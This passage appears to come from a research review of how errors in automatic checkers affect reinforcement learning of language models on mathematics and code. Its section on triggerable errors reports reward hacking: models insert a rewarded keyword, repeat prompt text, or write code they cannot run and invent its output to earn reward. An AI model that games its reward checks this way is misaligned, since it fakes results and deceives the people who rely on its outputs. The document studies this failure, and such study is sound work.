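In another experiment, the researchers deliberately gave the corrections the wrong error rates. The backward correction did worse when the assumed rates were too high, while errors in the assumed false negative rate hardly affected the forward correction. The forward result fits the algebra, in which a wrong rate changes the baseline but not the expected direction of the update.

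The forward correction was also tested on a checker's natural errors, with a small language model rechecking rejected answers to estimate the false negative rate. Average accuracy rose from 31.6% to 33.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from 39.7% to 42.5% for the distilled model, and from 41.1% to 43.1% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Using the small model's verdicts directly as the reward gave much lower averages of 27.0%, 32.1% and 29.6% for the same three models, respectively.

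Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment, by Egashira and colleagues, in which random errors mostly delayed learning on arithmetic tasks. However, an OLMo model also finished at a lower accuracy when the false negative rate was 50%.

### Comparing the thresholds

The table gives symmetric flip rates for Lv and colleagues and matching flip rates for the others. If the onset is at the lowest rate tested, the loss could begin at a lower rate.

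| Study | Model | Algorithm | Unit of flipping | Onset of loss | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | PPO | Question | About 40% | 50% |
| Lv and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | PPO | Question | 30% or lower | 30% or lower |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B | Dr. GRPO | Response | About 15% | Unknown |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | Dr. GRPO | Response | 10%, lowest tested | Unknown |
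| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B | Dr. GRPO | Response | 15%, lowest tested | Unknown |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | Dr. GRPO | Response | None up to 35% | Unknown |
| Cai and colleagues | Three Qwen-based models | GRPO | Response | 15%, only rate tested | Not tested |

The unit of flipping may matter, since the runs that flipped whole questions include the most tolerant model, but it probably doesn't explain most of the spread. Whole-group flips protect unanimous groups through GRPO's group mean, but Lv and colleagues used PPO. Llama-3.1-8B also failed at 30% with the same kind of flips.

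The starting point seems more important. Qwen2.5-7B began at 5% and could make most of its gain by changing how it presented its solutions, which is easy to learn from noisy rewards. If the other models already presented their answers properly, more of their gain depended on telling right answers from wrong ones. Qwen2.5 models may also be unusually easy to improve on MATH-500, since their mathematical versions have improved on it even with random rewards. But this can't fully explain the result for Qwen2.5-7B, which learned nothing at a 50% flip rate, where rewards are also random.

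Lv and colleagues also report the score of their best checkpoint, while El Mansouri and colleagues report the last one, which favors Lv and colleagues in the comparison. Lv and colleagues trained with PPO, which normally includes ratio clipping, and used no KL penalty, while El Mansouri and colleagues used a KL penalty and no clipping. Each step pooled 512 responses in one experiment and apparently 320 in the other, so the second had less data to average out the noise.

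Model size doesn't explain the pattern, since Llama-3.2-3B lost almost nothing at a matching rate of 35% and the larger Qwen3-4B lost 27 points under the same training recipe. The most useful comparison would train both models with clipping restored and several seeds each, and report their scores before training and after clean training. This would show whether Llama-3.2-3B was robust to the flips or had little to gain from training.

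## Code experiments

Random flipping barely affected one set of code experiments and clearly hurt another. At a 20% flip rate, Plesner and colleagues' main model lost 0.6 points of a 40-point training gain. Rad and colleagues trained a smaller model with errors equivalent to a 15% flip rate, and it lost more than a quarter of its gain. The first model had almost stopped improving when training ended, while the second was still improving. In theory, this difference alone should greatly affect how much of the gain flipping removes.

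### Whole-group flips on Python exercises

In their main experiment, Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with whole-group flips on 374 MBPP exercises and tested it on 90 others. They completed 37 runs at nine flip rates, including zero.

The reward is again the fraction of an exercise's three tests that a program passes, so it can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

The scores below are the average reward on the validation exercises with unflipped tests. Each run's score is the mean of its last two evaluations, at steps 239 and 259, which avoids picking a lucky checkpoint. The ± figures are standard deviations across runs.

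| Flip rate | Runs | Late score | Difference from clean, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.890 ± 0.014 | – |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.882 ± 0.018 | −0.8 (−4.3 to +2.7) |
| 0.10 | 6 | 0.884 ± 0.018 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 0.15 | 4 | 0.885 ± 0.008 | −0.5 (−2.7 to +1.7) |
| 0.20 | 4 | 0.884 ± 0.012 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.876 ± 0.007 | −1.4 (−3.5 to +0.8) |
| 0.30 | 4 | 0.870 ± 0.004 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
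| 0.40 | 4 | 0.806 ± 0.031 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 0.50 | 4 | 0.355 ± 0.339 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

The starting model scored 0.487, so training kept 95% of its gain at a 30% flip rate and 79% at 40%.

The small losses up to 20% don't show that flipping is harmless at those rates. To claim that two rewards are equivalent, an experimenter must choose a tolerable loss, say one point, and show that the whole interval lies within it. Every interval in the table extends well beyond a one-point loss. With this much variation between runs, narrowing an interval to plus or minus one point would take about 15 runs with each reward, at about 64 GPU-hours per run. Even then, the rewards would count as equivalent only if the measured difference were almost exactly zero.

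All the differences from clean training also depend on the same four clean runs. The scores from 5% to 20% are nearly identical, so the apparent loss of about half a point could mean that the clean runs were slightly lucky. Comparing the flipped runs with one another avoids this problem. The 17 runs at flip rates of 5% to 20% averaged 1.4 points more than the four runs at 30%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 2.3 points. Unless light flipping improves the model, this suggests that the loss begins at 30% or lower. The comparison with clean runs is conclusive only at 40%. The evidence is weaker than the interval suggests because the runs to pool were chosen after the results were known.

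### The onset depends on the score

The loss seems to begin at a lower flip rate if each run is judged by its best checkpoint. Plesner and colleagues calculated how often chance alone would produce a difference in best scores at least as large as the one observed: 31% of the time at a 15% flip rate, 2.8% at 25% and 2.3% at 30%. The last two are statistically significant by the usual 5% standard. But because eight flip rates are compared against one baseline, a standard correction lowers the threshold to about 0.6%, and neither result meets it. Some runs also continued past step 259, which gave them more chances at a high score.

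Pass@k is stricter about each program because it counts only programs that pass all three tests. Pass@1 was 0.814 in two clean runs and 0.816 at a 15% flip rate, but fell to 0.756 at 40%. Pass@16 stayed at 0.894, so the model still solved about 80 of the 90 exercises at least once in 16 attempts.

The two measures can diverge because pass@16 hardly depends on how reliably the model solves an exercise. If its success rate on an exercise falls from 90% to 60%, pass@1 drops by 30 points, but the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is still above 99.9%. Flipping 40% of the rewards therefore left the model able to solve about as many exercises, but less consistently. This matters to someone who uses the model's first answer, and much less to someone who can generate 16 programs and test them all. The starting model may also have been able to solve nearly all of these exercises occasionally,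 in which case pass@16 had little to do with training.

### What the model can learn at a 50% flip rate

At a 50% flip rate, the average late score was below the starting model's, which puts the breakdown point at 50%, as the theory predicts. But the four runs finished far apart. Their scores at step 259 had a mean of 0.347 and a standard deviation of 0.371, so at least one must have finished above 0.5 and at least one below 0.2.

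The four runs' best scores averaged 0.599, 11 points above the starting model. Part of that gain comes from picking the highest of about 13 evaluations. The model could also still learn to put its answers in code blocks, because the 0.25 penalty for a response without one is never flipped.

Suppose four of 16 responses pass every test and earn a reward of 1, four fail every test and earn 0, and eight contain no code block and earn −0.25. A flip swaps the ones and zeros but leaves the penalties alone, so the group's mean stays at 0.125 and its standard deviation at 0.515. A passing program gets an advantage of +1.70 without the flip and −0.24 with it, and a failing program gets the reverse. At a 50% flip rate, both average +0.73, while a response without code always gets −0.73, so training on this group favours writing a program regardless of whether it is correct.

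This lesson alone could have raised Qwen3 8B's score a lot. Plesner and colleagues found that early responses were often long and repetitive and ran out of tokens before giving an answer. If the starting model's complete programs scored 0.80 on average, its overall score of 0.487 would mean that about 30% of its responses had no code. Always including code would then raise the score to 0.80 without any improvement in programming. These figures are only an illustration, since Plesner and colleagues didn't measure how many responses were cut off. As they point out, their results don't separate better presentation from better problem-solving. The same doubt applies to the good scores at 30% and 40%, and to the mathematics results of Lv and colleagues.

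Standardisation can also make the test results misleading at a 50% flip rate. Suppose that seven responses pass, one fails and eight have no code. The standard deviation of the rewards is 0.61 if the test results are not flipped and 0.30 if they are, so dividing by it magnifies the flipped advantages twice as much. Averaged over both cases, a passing program gets an advantage of +0.67 and the failing one gets +1.52. In groups like this, training favours the rarer test result, which is failure once most programs pass. This may have contributed to the collapse of some runs. Random drift is another likely cause, because these runs had no KL penalty.

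### Other models and a science test

There is much less evidence from other models. GLM4 9B was trained three times at each flip rate up to 10% and once at each higher rate. Its final score at 10% was slightly higher than with clean rewards, but the difference was smaller than the standard deviation between the flipped runs.

Llama 3.1 8B was trained twice with clean rewards and once at each flip rate. Its best scores in the two clean runs averaged 0.658. With flips, its best scores ranged from 0.643 at a 20% flip rate to 0.678 at 5%, with no steady decline as the rate rose. Training was unstable even with clean rewards, and the average score fell to 0.505 by the end. At a 10% flip rate, the score fell from 0.651 to 0.542. Judging the model by its best checkpoint hides most of this decline, and one run per flip rate is too few to tell whether flips helped or hurt. These results therefore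 don't contradict the mathematics experiments of Lv and colleagues, in which the same model failed at a 30% flip rate.

Plesner and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B on 250 multiple-choice science questions from GPQA and tested it on the 198 questions in the Diamond subset. They used GSPO, a relative of GRPO that computes the probability ratio for whole responses instead of single tokens. The starting model scored 0.540. With one training run per reward setting, the best scores were 0.600 with clean rewards, 0.604 at a 5% flip rate and 0.603 at 30%.

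A flip rate of 30% does not seem to lower the score here, but the experiment could easily have missed a loss. Clean training improved the score by only 6 points, or about 12 questions. If flipping had removed a quarter of that gain, the score would have been 1.5 points lower, or three questions. A single run with each reward can't detect a change that small, especially when the scores come from the best checkpoints.

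### Claims that the revision withdrew

In the first version of their paper, from April 2026, Plesner and colleagues concluded that RLVR tolerates up to 15% noise without significant loss. In the revised version, they report small average losses at noise rates up to 20%, but state that these measurements come from one setting and don't establish a general tolerance threshold.

The first version also suggested that flips might act as a regulariser, keeping the model from fitting its training problems too closely, partly because the clean runs lost more of their peak score by the end of training than the runs with a 10% flip rate. The two clean runs of Qwen3 8B peaked at 0.901 on average and finished at 0.864, a drop of 3.7 points. Most of this apparent benefit disappeared in the revision, which uses more data, with four clean runs, and compares all runs at the same step. The clean runs now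 drop by 1.6 points, compared with 0.8 at a 10% flip rate.

The other evidence was a toy experiment on the Ackley function, a standard test surface with two inputs and many local minima. A simplified version of GRPO got stuck near its starting points without noise, made progress towards the global minimum with moderate noise, and did worse with very strong noise. But the experiment added random numbers to the reward, which is different from inverting a whole group. Escaping a local minimum also means optimising the training objective better, whereas a regulariser improves performance on new problems, and the Ackley experiment has none to test on. The revision keeps the experiment only as an illustration and describes regularisation as an untested hypothesis.

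The main sweep doesn't support the idea either, since every flipped setting had a lower average late score than clean training. Most of the intervals include a small benefit, though, so the sweep doesn't rule one out.

In the first version, Qwen3 4B seemed more robust than Qwen3 8B at a 40% flip rate, with a best score of 0.804 against 0.769. With more runs, Qwen3 8B's average rose to about 0.817, which put it ahead of Qwen3 4B.

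### A smaller model on harder problems

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and tested it on 594 others. They used standard GRPO with eight responses per prompt and no KL penalty, and decided separately for each response whether to flip its reward. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps, enough to see every problem twice. During evaluation the model always chose its most likely next token, so pass@1 is the share of problems it solved with its single answer.

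The starting model solved 12.8% of the validation problems, and clean training raised this to 20.8%. In the table below, the share of the clean gain is the improvement over the starting model as a percentage of those 8 points. The last two columns give the learning speed the mean-field equation predicts, relative to clean training, for a prompt the model solves 13% of the time and for one it solves half the time.

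| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Pass@1 | Share of clean gain | Predicted speed at 13% | Predicted speed at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | 73% | 52% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | 40% | 52% | 42% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | 23% | 23% | 42% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −158% | −7% | −10% |

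Among the settings with errors, only J = 0 is symmetric, with a flip rate of 50%. The settings at J = 0.7 and J = 0.3 have the same J as symmetric flip rates of 15% and 35%, but a different balance between the two kinds of error. The onset is therefore at a matching rate of 15%, the lowest tested.

In their ICML abstract, Rad and colleagues report that the experiments reproduce the predicted boundary at J = 0. Accuracy did move in the predicted directions, rising clearly at J = 0.3 and above and falling at J = −0.1. At J = 0 the model gained 0.6 points, or about four problems, which is probably too little to count as learning. But the table has no setting between 0 and 0.3, so these results don't show exactly where the boundary is.

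At J = 0.3, the model did better when all the errors were false negatives. Rad and colleagues cite late-training rates to account for this, but those rates predict the opposite, as explained earlier, and a model at 15% accuracy is far from late training. The effect of standardisation on hard prompts fits the result better, as the predicted speeds at 13% accuracy show.

The asymmetric runs by Plesner and colleagues can't show which kind of error is worse. These runs used the procedure with two draws per group, which leaves a group's advantages unchanged, reversed or zero. Swapping the two error rates doesn't change the probabilities of these outcomes, so the model receives the same training signal either way, apart from the small effect of the format penalty.

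### Do flips only slow training down?

For whole-group flips, the mean-field equation predicts that training with flip rate p takes exactly 1/(1 − 2p) times as long as clean training. In the MBPP sweep, a run with a 40% flip rate should therefore score about as well near step 250 as a clean run does near step 50.

The equation also predicts how the losses should grow with the flip rate. Late in clean training, the remaining error falls with the square of the number of steps, so slowing training by 1/(1 − 2p) multiplies that error by 1/(1 − 2p)². If the clean runs end with e points still to learn, the loss from flipping is

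e · [1/(1 − 2p)² − 1]

Setting e to 0.35 reproduces the measured loss of 8.4 points at a 40% flip rate. With the same value, the formula gives losses of 0.6 points at 20%, 1.1 at 25% and 1.8 at 30%, compared with measured losses of 0.6, 1.4 and 2.0.

The agreement is good, but it is weak evidence for this equation. The value of e comes from the loss at 40%, and the interval around that loss is wide enough that the prediction at 30% could be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.9 points. A learning curve that approaches its limit exponentially fits about as well. A stricter test would check whether the clean runs scored about 0.81 near step 50. The results support the broader idea that clean training was nearly complete, which left time for a moderately slower run to catch up. Some runs continued to improve after step 259.

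Rad and colleagues' runs ended while accuracy was still rising in every setting with a positive J, so slower learning directly lowered the scores. The measured shares of the clean gain, from 73% down to 23%, are close to the predicted speeds. They needn't match exactly, because the average accuracy of 13% covers prompts of very different difficulty. At a flip rate of 15%, their model lost 27% of its gain, while Qwen3 8B lost about 1% on MBPP. The stage at which training stopped may explain much of this difference, but Plesner and colleagues also flipped whole groups, which keeps unanimous groups unanimous. Their training steps pooled 768 responses rather than 128, and their model may have gained more from learning to present its answers.

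At J = −0.1, accuracy fell much faster than the equation predicts. The equation predicts a fall at no more than about a tenth of the speed at which accuracy rises with clean rewards, a drop of less than a point over the run. The model lost nearly all its ability and solved about one problem in 594. Rad and colleagues suggest that responses may have grown too long as the model got worse. Their training software gives cut-off responses a reward of 0, which adds false negatives and lowers J further.

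Failure may also be easier to learn than success. In this setting, a failing program receives an average reward of 0.6, whatever the reason it fails, and a correct one receives 0.5. A single change in the model's behavior, such as printing answers in the wrong format, can make it fail every problem, while learning to solve them usually requires different improvements for different problems. The mean-field equation treats each prompt separately, so it leaves out the effect of a change that spreads across prompts.

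## Errors that do not behave like random flips

With random flips, the chance that an answer's reward is wrong depends only on whether the answer is correct. Both the factor 1 − 2p and the tolerance measured in the flipping experiments depend on this. Most real errors are different. A wrong answer key always rejects the same correct answers, and some checkers accept any response that contains a certain phrase. At the same error rate, some of these errors do less damage than random flips, while others ruin the model.

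### Wrong answer keys

If a problem's answer key is wrong, correct answers earn no reward. The reward for wrong answers depends on where the key came from. Let w be the share of problems with wrong keys, and m the share of the model's wrong answers that match the wrong key.

| Error | Correct answers earn | Wrong answers earn | J on an affected problem | Average J over all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
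| Inverted reward | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 − 2w |
| Arbitrary wrong number as key | 0 | Almost always 0 | About 0 | About 1 − w |
| Model's own mistake as key | 0 | 1 in a share m of cases | −m | 1 − (1 + m)w |

An answer key that is an arbitrary wrong number produces false negatives but hardly any false positives, which violates the assumption that both kinds of error are equally common. Most of the affected problems then contribute nothing to training. If half of the keys are wrong in this way, the model in effect trains on half as many problems, whereas inverting the rewards on half of the problems would leave no average signal.

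Yang and colleagues tested this case on 800 mathematics problems by replacing some answer keys with strings that the model was unlikely to produce. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 24.8% on six mathematics tests before training. After training, it averaged 44.5% with 10% of the keys wrong, 38.7% with 30% wrong and 36.1% with 50% wrong.

Answer keys taken from a model's own mistakes are worse because they reward errors that the model tends to make. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on such keys, using GRPO with 16 responses per problem. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell steadily as the share of wrong keys grew, with a loss of 1.5 points at 10% wrong keys and 9.8 points at 100%. The smaller loss could be chance, because two of the tests are AIME competitions with 30 problems each, and one AIME problem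 moves the average by 0.7 points. The larger loss is more convincing because accuracy fell by about 9 points on MATH-500, which has 500 problems.

The model's average training reward was 149% higher with the wrong answer keys than with correct ones, and its outputs became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, in which training entrenches the model's existing mistakes and discourages exploration. The trained model still beat the starting model with a single attempt per problem, but it scored up to 6.1 points lower with several attempts.

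The single-attempt gain does not fit the theory. When all the keys are wrong, J is −m, so accuracy should fall below its starting level. Instead it rose almost as much as it did with a reward for merely boxing the answer. The format probably explains this, since a response must present its answer readably to match even a wrong key.

Training with random numbers as answer keys had the opposite result. J is then about zero, so the theory predicts drift with no consistent direction, but accuracy ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below the starting model's. Rare accidental matches may be the cause. A single matching response in a group of 16 gets an advantage of +3.9, and if the keys are whole numbers, training also favours whole-number answers to problems that need another kind of answer.

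### The dispute over robustness

Zhu and Kang argue that earlier claims of robustness to wrong rewards are invalid. They mainly dispute *Spurious Rewards* (2025), in which Shao, Li and colleagues trained the same model on answer keys taken from its own wrong answers. The model gained 24.1 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points with correct keys.

Many of those "wrong" keys were correct. Zhu and Kang checked 20 by hand and found eight correct. They then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, compared the keys with these lists, and removed 16.4% of the data as a result. Some correct keys had been labelled wrong because the problem had several valid answers, and others because the original checker failed to recognise an equivalent form. Training on the remaining keys left the model about 9 points behind clean training on MATH-500, rather than 5. The two teams used different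 training software, so removing the correct keys may not account for the whole difference.

This criticism doesn't apply to the flipping experiments, because they invert the verdicts of a working checker and don't rely on incorrect answer keys. Zhu and Kang raise a different objection to Lv and colleagues, that real checkers are usually deterministic and don't flip verdicts at random. This limits what the flipping results imply about real checkers, but it doesn't make the measurements wrong. Zhu and Kang also say that Lv and colleagues claimed models can learn from random rewards with a loss of only 3%. That loss occurred at a 40% flip rate, and the model learned nothing at 50%, where rewards are random.

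Gupta and Joshi resolve the dispute by pointing out that the two sides studied different kinds of error. The measured losses are also closer than the word "destructive" suggests. With half of the keys wrong, the algorithms that Zhu and Kang tried as remedies ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below clean training, while Lv and colleagues' model lost 3.8 points at a 40% flip rate. At 50%, keys from the model's own mistakes do less harm than random flips, which is the result the table gives for any m below 1.

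The difference matters more for corrections. Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction of Cai and colleagues the true share of wrong keys, and it still failed. The correction assumes that every correct answer has the same chance of losing its reward. With wrong keys, that chance is close to zero on some problems and 100% on others.

Zhu and Kang also studied human annotators' errors in BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries. They corrected 372 of 600 examples, or 62%, and trained five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters on each version. Training on the original examples lowered accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points. If every faulty example had inverted the reward, J would have been −0.24. Rad and colleagues' model lost nearly all its ability at a J of −0.1, so these errors didn't act like inversions. A faulty query mostly withholds reward from correct answers, and it may sometimes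 still return the right result.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models for 500 steps to add and subtract decimal numbers, with new problems at every step. Some checkers made random errors in one direction only. Others made errors that depended on a feature of the response, accepting any response that contained a chosen word or any answer within 10% of the right one. The table shows pass@1 after training.

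| Checker | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Clean | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random, accepts 20% of wrong answers | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Random, accepts 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random, rejects 20% of correct answers | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Random, rejects 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
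| Accepts any response with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

(The starting models scored 53.3% and 28.3% when sampled less randomly, so part of the gain from training may be steadier output.)

Egashira and colleagues conclude that random errors mostly delay learning. This fits Qwen better than OLMo, which lost 13.5 points when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. J is 0.5 in that case, as it is at a symmetric flip rate of 25%. OLMo lost more from false negatives than from false positives, as expected from the effect of standardisation on a model close to full accuracy. Qwen lost slightly more from false positives.

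The two keywords had very different effects. When the keyword was "Certainly", Qwen added it to its responses and otherwise solved problems much as before. Once every response earned a reward, the rewards gave it nothing more to learn from, and pass@1 stalled at 64.3%. Its pass@16 was 90.0%, almost the same as after clean training. When the keyword was "python", Qwen began writing code it couldn't run and then inventing the result.

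J doesn't explain this collapse. Both keyword checkers accept every correct answer, so J equals one minus the false positive rate and is never negative. The theory therefore predicts that learning will slow and perhaps stop. But the theory assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be rewarded. Here, the checkers' error rate rose as the model learned to produce the kind of wrong answer that was always rewarded.

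Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage to predict whether it does harm. This is the average clean advantage of the responses that contain the trigger, and it is positive if those responses tend to be better than the others in their group. They tested this by training OLMo separately with each of dozens of three-word phrases as the trigger.

| Rewarded phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
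|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The phrases "to the result" and "reason step by" were almost equally common at the start of training. "To the result" belongs to a normal solution, while "reason step by" appears in the prompt, which the model learned to repeat instead of answering. "Let me verify" had about the same conditional advantage as "reason step by" but was half as common, and the model learned to solve the problems without it. An error rate measured before training would not have shown these differences.

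A keyword does less harm if it earns a reward only some of the time. Suppose a wrong answer with the keyword earns a reward with probability q, and responses with and without the keyword are correct with probabilities a₁ and a₀. Using the keyword pays if

a₁ + q(1 − a₁) > a₀

If responses with "python" are almost never correct, the condition becomes q > a₀, where a₀ is the share of other responses that are correct. At q = 1, including the keyword increases expected reward as long as the other responses are sometimes wrong. At q = 0.8, it does so only while they are correct less than 80% of the time, and at q = 0.5, less than 50%. This fits the results of Egashira and colleagues. At 80%, Qwen's performance first declined and then partly recovered after about 100 steps, and at 50%, training worked almost as well as with clean rewards.

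False negatives tied to a feature are less dangerous, because a model can learn to avoid the feature. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. But a model can't always avoid the feature. If a checker rejects every answer in some subject, the model has nothing to learn from in that subject.

The collapse with "python" and the plateau with "Certainly" recurred across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model. But all the experiments used one arithmetic task and deliberately chosen triggers, so they show that these failures can happen but not how often ordinary checkers cause them.

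### What real checkers do

Real checkers also violate the assumption that errors in a group are independent. The correlation of 0.53 that Xin estimated for groups of eight responses has a 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.56. For k responses with correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent responses is

k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ)

which comes to 1.70 here. Sampling more responses to the same problem therefore does little to average out the checker's mistakes. The correlation also depends on the form of the answer. It was about zero for answers with units written in words, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots.

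Part of the correlation may reflect differences in error rate between problems. Suppose a checker misjudges 40% of responses on half of the problems and none on the rest, with independent errors within each problem. Pooling all the problems gives a correlation of 0.25. Xin doesn't separate this effect from dependence within a problem. Either way, a single flip rate describes the checker poorly. If the error rate depends on the problem, the same problems will get unreliable rewards every time they come up, much as with persistent flips.

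Correlated errors aren't necessarily worse than independent ones. If a checker rejects all eight correct answers to a problem, they all receive the same reward, whereas rejecting only one would make that answer look worse than the other seven.

To measure directly how weak unit tests affect training, Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP exercises with either the original tests or the much larger extended suite, using five random seeds for each. The original tests' errors are persistent and one-sided. After 400 steps, the model trained with the original tests had earned 8.37 points more training reward than the model trained with the extended suite. On new problems it scored only 0.20 points lower, and the upper confidence bound on that gap was 0.75 points.

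These false positives behaved differently from the keyword "python". Programs that failed the extended tests made up about 15% of the rewarded ones throughout training, and only about half of these failing programs contained real bugs. Their share stayed roughly constant in 800-step runs with two other models, though one experiment was too small to rule out moderate growth. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. In the exercise with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so training had not settled on one exploit. A bug that goes undetected by the tests for one exercise usually doesn't help with another, whereas "python" worked on every problem.

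In about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, so training probably reinforced some bugs in those groups. Zhang's result also does not rule out some harm. Both versions of training improved the model by only about 2 points on new problems, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the gain. A stronger test would need a model that gains more from clean training.

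### Gains from a coin-toss reward

Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 points on MATH-500, from 49.4% to 70.8%, when Shao and colleagues gave every response a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. This corresponds to p = 0.5, where the reward carries no information about correctness. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct lost accuracy with the same reward. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, rewards other than the one for correct answers changed the Qwen model's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

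Researchers disagree about what causes the gain. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes it to ratio clipping, which can change the model even when the rewards carry no information, and which favours habits the model already has. The habit in this case is writing solutions as Python code without running it, which rose from 65% of responses to over 90%. Before training, such solutions were correct 60.9% of the time and the others 28.0%, so if those accuracies stayed fixed, even using code every time would add only 11.5 points. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead attributes the gain to test problems in the model's training data. Gupta and Joshi report its finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this explanation by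 identifying network layers involved in the switch to memorised answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds the clipping effect too small to act as a learning signal and reports gains in models outside the Qwen family, which it attributes to the strength of the model.

An improvement in Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 doesn't show that the model learned from correct rewards, because coin-toss rewards produced 74% of the clean gain. Only 7.7 of the 29.1 points depended on the reward being informative, so a flip rate that destroyed all the information could reduce the gain by only about a quarter. Zhu and Kang found a loss of about 9 points with entirely wrong answer keys, which is large because it is roughly the whole advantage of correct rewards over random ones. Comparisons between clean and flipped runs of this model, such as those of Cai and colleagues,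 remain useful, but they need a coin-toss run as the baseline instead of the untrained model. The results of Lv and colleagues and of Plesner and colleagues are less exposed to this problem, because their main models did not reliably improve at a 50% flip rate.
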